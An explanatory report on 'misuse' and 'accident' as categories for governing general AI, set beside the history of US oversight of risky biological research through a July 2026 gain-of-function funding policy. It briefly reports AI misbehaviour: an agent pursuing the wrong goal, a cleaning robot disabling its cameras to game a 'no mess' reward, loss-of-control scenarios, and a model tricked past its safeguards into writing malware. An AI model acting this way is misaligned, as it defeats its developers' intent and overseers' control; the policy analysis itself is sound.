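# Misuse and Accident as Categories for Governing General AI Capabilities

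## What do "misuse" and "accident" mean in AI policy?

People who work on AI policy most often sort the harms that AI might cause into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by a person to cause harm, as when a fraudster clones an executive's voice and talks an employee into transferring money. An accident is harm that the people who built or used the technology did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Unintended harm is still an accident if those people were careless, for example if an engineer skipped the tests.

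### Terms from AI and from biology

The division is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI, which can do so many kinds of task that nobody can list its uses in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems with software that specialises in one function. The report grew out of the 2023 intergovernmental AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, and had more than 100 expert contributors. It defines capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. This definition does not include the purpose for which a system is used. A model that can write working software can also help to write malware, which makes it a dual-use technology, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful applications.

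Misalignment concerns what an AI system tends to do, which is separate from what it can do. A misaligned system pursues something its developers or users did not want. This differs from merely making an error, as when a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle. Bengio and colleagues illustrate misalignment with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. If a misaligned system does harm that no person wanted, the harm is an accident under the definition above, although many writers prefer to treat misalignment as a separate category.

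Biologists have a similar pair of terms, biosafety and biosecurity. In its July 2026 policy on life-sciences research, the United States Government (2026) defined biosafety as the practices, controls and containment infrastructure that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure to, or release of, pathogens and toxins. It defined biosecurity as guarding and keeping track of the most dangerous agents, along with the materials and knowledge connected to them, so that nobody obtains them without permission, loses them, steals or diverts them, misuses them or releases them on purpose.

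The match with accident and misuse is close but not exact. The biosecurity list includes "loss", and a technician who leaves a vial in a taxi has lost it without meaning any harm. The items on the list are all failures to control who has the material, and malice is only one cause of such failures. Bengio and colleagues use "biosecurity" more broadly, to include protection against pathogens that arise naturally. The narrower American sense is the useful one for a comparison with AI misuse.

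### How AI researchers came to divide risk this way

The accident category came first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to move the public discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligent machines and towards faults that engineers could study in existing systems. They sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

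The designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path, because its objective gives the vase no value. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own cameras. The designer may also know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody wants it to ask about every item. Even when the objective is correct and easy to check, the learning can go badly. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Nobody intends harm in any of these cases. Amodei and colleagues also supported work on security, but treated it as a different class of problem.

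*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) deals with intentional harms, which it presents as the neglected half of a subject where AI safety research had dealt with unintended ones. It has 26 authors, including Amodei, and builds on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford that brought AI researchers together with specialists in drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It "loosely" defines malicious use as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covers digital attacks such as automated hacking, physical attacks such as armed consumer drones, and political attacks such as mass surveillance and targeted propaganda.

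Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out mass unemployment and races in which rival groups with no ill will cut corners on safety. They called such threats real and urgent but beyond the paper's scope. The third category that later schemes added was therefore already recognized in 2018. The vocabulary was still unsettled, because the paper also referred to "unintentional forms of AI misuse", with algorithmic bias as the example, and that phrase makes no sense if misuse is deliberate by definition.

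By early 2019, misuse and accident had become a standard pair. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called dividing AI risks into these two categories "a prevailing approach in the field". They cited only a few introductory texts and comments by scholars and journalists, which is thin evidence for a claim about a whole field, but Dafoe was well placed to judge because he had co-written the 2018 paper. They criticised the division because, in their view, it hides structural risk, which comes from incentives and competition among many actors and would remain even if one actor changed its behaviour.

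Governments adopted the distinction between misuse and accident anyway. In announcing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, the UK Government reported that the signatory countries saw substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. "Unintended issues of control" is much narrower than "accident", since it would hardly cover a robot breaking a vase.

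### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues now sort AI risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content (such as fraud and fake sexual images), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as fabricated information and faulty code, and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the wide deployment of AI across society, and the report covers two of them, effects on the labour market and effects on people's ability to make their own choices.

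The report uses "malicious use" and "misuse" interchangeably, and its term "malfunction" covers what "accident" covered in 2016. Systemic risk overlaps with structural risk but is not identical to it, because the spread of AI can harm a labour market whether or not competition drove that spread. Bengio and colleagues point out that "systemic risk" has another meaning in European law, where it refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

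They also state that the three categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and their own chapters show this. Manipulation is listed under malicious use, but the chapter includes companion apps that foster dependence although nobody set out to harm the user. Loss of control is listed under malfunctions, but they accept that a person could design or instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free of it, in which case the system would be doing what that person told it to do.

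Grey and Segerie (2025) draw the boundaries differently in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety. Their main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and they treat accidents as a "risk amplifier", something that makes every other risk likelier and worse. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as intended, whereas Grey and Segerie describe misalignment as the case where a system works exactly as programmed but pursues the wrong goal. The robot that knocks over the vase has therefore malfunctioned under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but worked as programmed under Grey and Segerie's. Grey and Segerie concede that most real risks will mix their categories, and they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many did not fit cleanly into any one category.

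### Two ambiguities in "intended"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "intend." Suppose a driver who is late for dinner sets the cruise control well above the speed limit and hits a cyclist on a bend. The driver meant to speed but not to hit anyone, so people can disagree about whether the crash was misuse or an accident.

Whether the collision counts as misuse or an accident depends first on whose intention counts. The cruise control held the speed it was set to, but the carmaker's manual tells drivers to keep to the limit, so by the maker's intention the driver misused the car. By the driver's intention, the collision was an accident, because the driver wished the cyclist no harm. European law judges AI misuse by the maker's intention. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the purpose the provider intends for a system but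 may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The definition does not require malice.

If an AI system is driving a car and the passenger says only "get me home by seven", the system may speed even though neither its maker nor the passenger chose that. Whether the system itself intended to speed is unclear, because it is disputed whether an AI can intend anything in the way a person does. Bengio and colleagues avoid this dispute by defining troublesome capabilities, including deception, in terms of a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. That is enough for an engineer who needs to test the system, but it is less useful to a court that has to decide who intended the harm.

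The founding texts differ on whose intent matters, and they don't acknowledge the difference. Amodei and colleagues judged accidents by what the designer intended, while Brundage and colleagues judged malicious use by what the attacker intended. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as intended "by its developer or user", but the developer and the user may intend different things. Suppose a criminal words a request so that a model bypasses its safeguards and writes malware. The model has done what its user intended but not what its developer intended, so the definition, read literally, makes this a malfunction even though it is plainly also malicious use. This overlap is not rare, because a safeguard against misuse has failed in some way whenever misuse gets through it.

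Even if everyone looks only at the driver, a second ambiguity remains, because the driver meant to speed but did not mean to hit anyone. The crash was misuse if a deliberate wrongful act is enough, but an accident if misuse also requires intending the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe lean towards the first definition, describing misuse as unethical use of AI, with malicious motives as the clearest cases. Brundage and colleagues lean towards the second, since they require an aim to undermine someone's security. American biology policy does not depend on this distinction, because its definition of dangerous research covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes.

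Even an intended result can be hard to classify, because the person who causes it may not consider it harmful. A government that uses AI to watch its dissidents may believe it is keeping order. Brundage and colleagues count outcomes as harmful "from the victim's point of view", so they can call the surveillance malicious even if the government disagrees.

Under the definitions at the start of this section, misuse requires an intention to cause harm, so the speeding driver had an accident. This makes misuse a fairly narrow category and accident a very broad one, which includes an unforeseeable fault, a skipped test, and a computer worm that a student releases as a prank and that reaches a hospital. A regulator would probably want to treat these three cases quite differently.

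### Four jobs for the division

People use the division between misuse and accident to explain what causes harm, select safeguards, assign responsibility, and decide which institution responds. It might work well for one of these purposes and badly for another, so the following sections test it on each.

Grey and Segerie use the categories to explain risks, sorting them by who or what bears primary responsibility in order to find where someone could intervene. The misuse label directs attention to a person's motives and access to the technology, while the accident label directs it to a flaw in design or training. The quality of the explanation depends on the sorting, and a harm with several causes can go under either heading, depending on which cause the investigator finds first.

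Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue that unintended failures and deliberate attacks require different protections, which is a reason to use the division between accident and misuse when selecting safeguards. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender computes a short number from the message, called a checksum, and sends both. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the numbers differ, noise has corrupted the message. A checksum doesn't protect against an enemy who alters the message, because the enemy can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender must compute the number with a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold.

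The example shows that a safeguard against accidents can fail completely against an attacker. It gives less support to the idea that accidents and misuse need separate sets of safeguards, since the check with the secret key also catches noise. Timing is another difficulty, because a developer has to choose most safeguards before release, when no user has yet formed an intention that anyone could examine.

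Questions of responsibility usually arise after harm has occurred, when there may be evidence of what people intended. The distinction suggests a simple rule of blaming the user for misuse and the builder for an accident. The remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe for misuse is to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and for an accident it is to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. The European notion of foreseeable misuse complicates the rule, because a provider who could have foreseen the misuse may deserve part of the blame. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, complicate it further. Bengio and colleagues list liability for the harm agents cause among the open problems for policymakers, especially where several agents interact and nobody can tell when or how the failure occurred.

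Police forces, intelligence services and cybersecurity agencies ordinarily handle deliberate attacks, while safety regulators handle faulty products. Lin and colleagues propose a similar division for AI, with safety rules that emphasise testing before deployment and security rules that set cybersecurity standards and incident-response plans. Experts have tended to divide along the same line. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019 that people worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other dual-use fields, while people worried about accidents looked to machine-learning engineers. But an agency often has to decide whether a case belongs to it while the harm is still going on. When a hospital's computers fail, for example, the first responders may not know for days whether the cause is an attack or a bug.

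## How has biology overseen research that could cause harm?

The United States has regulated risky biological research since the 1970s, and for most of that time it had separate rules for accidents and misuse. The rules on accidents came about twenty years earlier. In 2013 officials began writing rules that cover both, and the policy they issued in July 2026 extends that approach to far more research. Most of these rules are conditions of federal funding, so they apply to a university that takes government grants but not to a company that pays for its own research.

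### Rules against laboratory accidents

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the strength of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. Containment could mean sealed cabinets and filtered air, or host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

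The scientists at Asilomar chose not to take up biological weapons, which an international treaty was about to outlaw. Their recommendations and the rules that followed dealt only with accidents. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, issued guidelines, still in force, for research with spliced DNA. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee to review experiments and check that containment is strong enough. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola virus.

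The guidelines also require institutions to report accidents. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, an online guide to the current rules, an institution has 30 days to report a significant accident or illness. It must immediately report a spill at level 2 if someone was clearly exposed, and a spill at level 3 or 4 if someone may have been. The duty depends on where the spill happened and whom it reached, regardless of whether the researcher was unlucky or reckless.

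### Rules against theft and misuse

In 1995 a man in Ohio with ties to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because no law forbade him to own the bacteria. In 1996 Congress responded by ordering the health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer. In 2002, after the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. A laboratory that holds a select agent must now register with the government, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access. These legal requirements apply regardless of who funds the research.

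Congress wrote the select-agent rules to prevent misuse, but the regulations also cover accidents. A registered laboratory must have both a biosafety plan and a security plan, and it must report releases as well as thefts.

The rules control materials and the people who handle them much more than they control which experiments an approved scientist runs or publishes. In 2004, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, addressed this gap in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern" by their effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective or widening the range of species that a pathogen can infect. The committee was worried about misuse, but it proposed to build its review of these experiments on the system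 that already checked experiments with spliced DNA for the risk of accidents, including the local biosafety committees.

The government did not give the committees that job at the time, but it did follow another of the report's recommendations and set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board popularised the term dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

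### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

In 2011 two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Madison, Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study flu because it affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people, and the teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. NIH had helped fund both teams.

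The advisory board feared that someone might copy the work, and in December 2011 it recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the methods. The following month, flu researchers around the world agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The halt lasted about a year, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* when the government issued new rules in February 2013. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after reviewing revised manuscripts. It recommended publishing both, and the papers appeared in full.

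The board's dispute with the journals was about misuse. Many of the scientists who objected to the experiments worried more about an accident, which leaving the methods out of a paper does not prevent. A virus that spreads between mammals could infect a laboratory worker and then that worker's family.

The dispute also came very late, when the viruses already existed and the papers were ready to print. At a 2018 National Academies workshop, recorded in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization called publication the last chance to catch a problem and argued that a worrying manuscript at that stage means oversight has already failed. American officials evidently agreed, since the rules they wrote after 2011 mostly apply before an experiment begins.

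### Two lists: the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014

In March 2012, while the dispute continued, the government told its agencies to look for DURC in the research they were funding. As the National Academies describe it, the policy covered research that officials could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". A project had to involve both an agent from a list of 15, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu, and an effect from a list of seven, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

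Requiring a match on both lists made the policy easy to apply but left gaps. The policy covered a project that changed which species Ebola virus could infect, but not one that did the same to a coronavirus, because the list of agents contained no coronaviruses. A coronavirus had caused the first SARS outbreak nine years earlier.

In February 2013 the government published two more documents. One was a draft policy that gave universities and individual scientists their own duties to look for DURC. Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) reported the official reasoning that researchers are often best placed to see how others could misuse their work. The final version, published in September 2014, made the principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) responsible for spotting possible DURC. The institution then reviewed the project,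 weighed its benefits and risks, and wrote a plan to reduce the risks if needed. Like the 2012 policy, this was a rule against misuse.

The other document of February 2013 was a framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, for deciding whether to fund H5N1 experiments like those in the dispute. Officials had to be confident that the laboratory could manage both the biosafety and biosecurity risks. This early rule addressed both accident and misuse, although it applied to very few experiments.

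Britain's three largest funders of life-science research required all applicants to consider how others could misuse their proposed work, rather than relying on a list of agents. They also gave reviewers guidance on how to assess the answers. Such a rule can cover a pathogen that nobody has thought to list, but it depends more on the applicant's imagination and candour. Garfinkel had doubts about how much of either to expect. In her experience, researchers want to do the right thing but have no time to think deeply about dual use, and they may come to see the reviews as another obstacle to science.

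### The funding pause and the policies of 2017 and 2024

A series of accidents in 2014 shifted attention again, from misuse to safety. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out anthrax bacteria that it wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of staff. Workers clearing a storeroom on NIH's campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. In October, less than a month after the final DURC policy for institutions, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and in these debates the phrase usually means making a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. The White House cited the recent accidents as a reason for the pause, so the kind of experiment that had raised fears of misuse in 2011 was now on hold largely because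 of fears about accidents.

The pause lasted until December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that grants to make viruses more dangerous would go through an extra review before a funding decision. The review applied to research likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" pathogen of pandemic potential, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent. As in the H5N1 framework, reviewers had to judge whether the laboratory could do the work safely and securely, but the new policy was not limited to one virus or a fixed list.

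The DURC policies also remained in force. A university that wanted to modify bird flu could now need approval from its biosafety committee, registration under the select-agent rules, a DURC review on campus and a federal review before funding, each with its own definition of what was dangerous.

In May 2024 the White House merged the reviews for dual use research of concern (DURC) and pandemic pathogens into one policy that dealt with accidents and misuse together. Its two categories were DURC, with a longer list of agents than before, and research that could make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) traced the overhaul to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan, China, that had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19.

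Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the new guidance an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that it was in many ways "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky experiments.

### Executive Order 14292

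The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China, and to suspend funding for such research elsewhere at least until the new policy was ready. It covered research that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society, and it did not distinguish between accident and misuse.

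NIH carried out the order through notices to its grant holders. In one, quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would terminate support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for all others. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its wording so vague and broad that it could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefit.

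### The July 2026 policy

The United States Government released its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. It replaced the dual use research of concern (DURC) policies of 2012 and 2014, the 2017 guidance on pandemic pathogens, and the 2024 policy that had merged them. The replacement took more than fourteen months. The select-agent rules remain in force.

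The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. This means work on a pathogen or toxin that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and that could also result in "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
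3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The definitions open by describing the policy as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". This is true only of the agents. The policy drops the list of 15 without replacing it, but the outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The clearest change is to the outcome about immunity, which no longer exempts work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

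Without a list, "biological agent" covers any microorganism that can cause disease in any living thing, or spoil food or water. Read literally, this includes bread mould. The policy therefore relies on the seven outcomes, and above all on the condition about societal consequences, to exclude harmless work. It defines these consequences as substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The effects can also include an "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge getting out, so an experiment can meet the condition even if no pathogen escapes.

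#### Purpose and result in one test

The definition covers three situations. A team that sets out to make a virus more transmissible "seeks" the outcome, whether or not it succeeds. A team that is studying something else and finds that its virus has become more transmissible "achieves" the outcome. The third phrase covers a team that has neither the aim nor the result yet, but whose planned work is quite likely to produce the outcome. The executive order had only "seek or achieve". The added phrase allows officials to stop an experiment because of a probable side effect.

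"Seeks" refers to the scientist's research aim, which is usually to understand or prevent a disease, and does not imply malice. The 2012 policy required reviewers to imagine someone misapplying the results, but the new definition requires them to consider only what the experiment could produce and how bad the consequences could be. A more transmissible virus counts in the same way whether it might escape the laboratory by accident or be stolen.

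Purpose and identity do matter elsewhere in the policy. A separate part bans federal funding for any life-science research, whatever the experiment, in a "country of concern" or by a foreign institution or individual that the government has listed as of concern. The policy also exempts purely computational research unless one of these entities is involved.

#### From attestation to review

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must decide whether the proposed research is DGOF or "potential DGOF", meaning research that could result in one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences for society. The investigator confirms the decision in writing. An official at the university then certifies that the application is accurate, under penalty of law.

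If the research might fall into either category, the investigator and a campus committee of at least five experts first analyze its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested in the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place. Under the older policies, a plan could allow a risky experiment to go ahead with precautions, but the new policy expressly rules this out.

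The proposal then goes to an independent third-party review body, which serves all the funding agencies and has about 90 days to make a recommendation. It can recommend funding only if it is satisfied that the research is not DGOF. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and must include specialists in biosafety and in biosecurity, along with people from medicine, ethics, law enforcement and other fields. Its independence is limited, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. In a declared health or farming emergency, or where research is critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a decision within 30 days.

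Oversight depends on investigators recognising and declaring the research. Funding agencies check the attestations on proposals they are considering, and the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. A scientist who wrongly answered "no" would therefore have at most a one-in-four chance of a random audit in a given year.

If a project turns out to be possible DGOF research after it has been funded, the investigator must stop work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The campus committee also checks at least once a year that each project the review body has approved is following its plan.

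#### Penalties

An institution or scientist that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as the whole university's. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages for defrauding the government.

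Under this policy, the same five-year maximum penalty applies to a scientist who deliberately files a false attestation and to one who fails to recognise and report DGOF research that nobody anticipated, though other laws may punish the first more heavily. The division between misuse and accident would suggest treating these two people very differently.

The ban covers only federal money. But a university that receives any federal life-science funding must screen all its life-science research and report each year any DGOF or potential DGOF work with non-federal funding. The government only encourages institutions with no federal funding to do the same.

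### A separate policy for accidents

Three weeks after releasing the July policy, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy to replace its guidelines from the 1970s. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. The draft would extend the rules from spliced or synthetic genetic material to nearly all laboratory research with biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes. Like the July policy, it depends less on how an organism was made than on what it can do. It would also apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever paid for the project.

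The draft is mostly about containing hazards and learning from accidents. According to a table from NIH (2026) comparing it with the current rules, institutions would have to tell NIH about any confirmed or possible infection caught in a laboratory, any escape that could endanger the community and any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4. They would report a mouse bite at level 2 only to their own safety office. The public can currently obtain reports to NIH through a freedom-of-information request. Under the draft, every institution would have to post all its incident reports online, including minor ones.

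NIH would also relax some current rules. The guidelines now forbid one member of a biosafety committee from approving experiments on behalf of the rest, but this would be allowed for certain low-risk experiments. Committees could also lower the containment for moderately dangerous agents without asking NIH. NIH would still make the first decision for agents in the most dangerous groups.

A university that works on a dangerous virus would therefore fall under both policies. Under the July policy, its expert committee and the federal review body would decide whether the experiment may receive federal money. Under the biosafety policy, its biosafety committee would decide what containment the experiment needs and handle any spill. The two committees may share members, since the July policy encourages universities to put biosafety committee members on the new one.

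Older rules treated accidents and misuse separately, but the July policy covers both and governs which experiments happen. The biosafety draft governs how laboratories carry out the experiments that remain. The draft also touches on deliberate harm, because its stated purpose includes the "secure conduct" of research and NIH asked for comments on biosecurity challenges. But its reporting rules still cover exposures, escapes and missing approvals, and a laboratory doesn't have to establish anyone's motive before filing a report.

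### The case for the July policy and the objections

HHS presented the policy as a move to judging research by its potential consequences "rather than a limited list of pathogens". HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised "clear, enforceable safeguards" in place of weak oversight. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave the fullest argument in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he set out three principles: some research is too risky to do at all, all biomedical research must watch for risks, and scientists, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report risks. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) added that work with biological agents can carry inherent risk even with strong safeguards. If so,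 better containment cannot make every experiment acceptable.

The complaint about lists has merit, because the 2012 list omitted coronaviruses and no list can include a pathogen that nobody has discovered or made yet. But the comparison somewhat overstates the new policy's improvement, since the pandemic-pathogen reviews of 2017 and 2024 had already gone beyond a fixed list.

ASM (2026), the microbiologists' professional society, supports oversight of pathogen research but objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF is ambiguous. The policy's wording supports the last objection. The government will not fund DGOF, which is research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but research with only the potential for such an outcome can go to review. The policy explains "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by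 relevant experts, but does not define "substantial". If experts put the chance of an outcome at one in ten, an investigator could reasonably place the project in either category.

Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford and still favours tighter controls, saw the same problem. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quoted him as saying that the ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", whereas in 2024 he had praised rules that were clearer and more specific. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all infectious disease research.

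Other critics accept that the research is dangerous but would respond differently. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, said the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe, because a ban could also stop research that detects, prevents and treats illness. Better facilities and training address the danger of accidents but would do little to keep a published method from an attacker. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the hospital infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi argued that ending the studies undermines "our primary defense" against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

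To address the worry about useful work, the government's policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products such as vaccines, and a footnote directs reviewers to weigh the benefits of such research against its possible harm. But the policy's opening section describes research that should not happen "in any circumstance", so it is unclear how much a benefit could count once a project meets the definition of DGOF.

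Nobody yet has good evidence of how much the policy discourages research. The reactions came within days of its release, before any investigator had filed an attestation under the new procedure, and neither the government nor its critics estimated how many projects the ban would stop. A scientist who risks a five-year funding ban would plausibly avoid borderline projects, though, and vague wording makes more projects borderline.

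### Waiting for guidance

Much of the ambiguity could disappear once agencies explain how they will apply the definitions. The policy gave them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. A list of foreign entities of concern was due the same day, and the review body was due a month earlier. By early December there was no public sign of any of the three, although agencies may have circulated drafts privately. The policy is inconsistent about the timetable, because another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own implementation guidance. Universities have until the same date to set up their review committees.

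The delay is holding up research. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, NIH said that research it had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready. FASEB, a federation of research societies, had told members in August, in its newsletter *Washington Update*, to expect a single review body for all agencies. That body does not exist yet, so it cannot clear any of the flagged projects, some of which have been on hold since 2025.

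## In biology, do the same safeguards stop accidents and attacks?

Refusing to fund an experiment, as the July 2026 policy does, can prevent both accidents and theft, because a dangerous virus that scientists never make cannot leak or be stolen. But most safeguards apply to work that goes ahead, and many of them protect against only accidents or only attacks. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, described two pathways by which a pathogen or toxin can harm people, one leading to a deliberate attack and the other to an accident during legitimate research.

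### Two pathways to harm

Both pathways start with planning. The attacker picks a weapon and a target, while the scientist forms a hypothesis. Each then looks up methods, obtains materials and equipment, and grows or alters the agent, and much of this work is the same whatever its purpose. The pathways separate at release, when the attacker spreads the agent on purpose or the scientist accidentally spills it or pricks a finger. Any later spread from person to person happens the same way in both cases. A scientist who has no accident can still help an attacker by publishing findings the attacker can use.

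Batalis matched these steps with safeguards that experts had proposed. The table groups the main safeguards by the kind of harm they can prevent or limit.

| Protects against | Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and attacks | Controls on materials and laboratory services | Suppliers check who wants a dangerous agent, a DNA sequence or an experiment, and why |
| Accidents and attacks | Conditions on research grants | Funders require safety and security measures before they pay |
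| Accidents and attacks | Safeguards on AI tools used in biology | Developers test models for dangerous output, limit access and collect reports of harm |
| Accidents and attacks | Preparation for outbreaks | Health agencies detect disease early and have tests, drugs and vaccines ready |
| Accidents only | Laboratory biosafety | Sealed cabinets, trained staff and set procedures keep the agent contained |
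| Accidents only | No-fault incident reporting | Staff report failures and near misses without fear of punishment, so that others can learn from them |
| Attacks only | Tracing an agent to its source | People who expect investigators to identify them are less likely to attack |
| Attacks only | Intelligence and police work | Agencies discover a plot and intervene before the release |
| Attacks only | Limits on publishing | Scientists and journals leave out details that an attacker could use |

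Safeguards against both accidents and attacks mostly apply when an attacker and a scientist do the same thing, such as buying materials, or after a release has happened. A vaccine, for example, works regardless of how the outbreak began.

Even a safeguard that helps against both accidents and attacks can be much weaker against attacks. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. When Batalis wrote, the American rules required only federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened their orders. If nine companies in ten screen, they will turn away most of the unqualified people who might have had an accident, but an attacker can look for the one that doesn't.

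Batalis also treats the attacker and the scientist as different people with different aims. Real cases do not always keep them apart.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979

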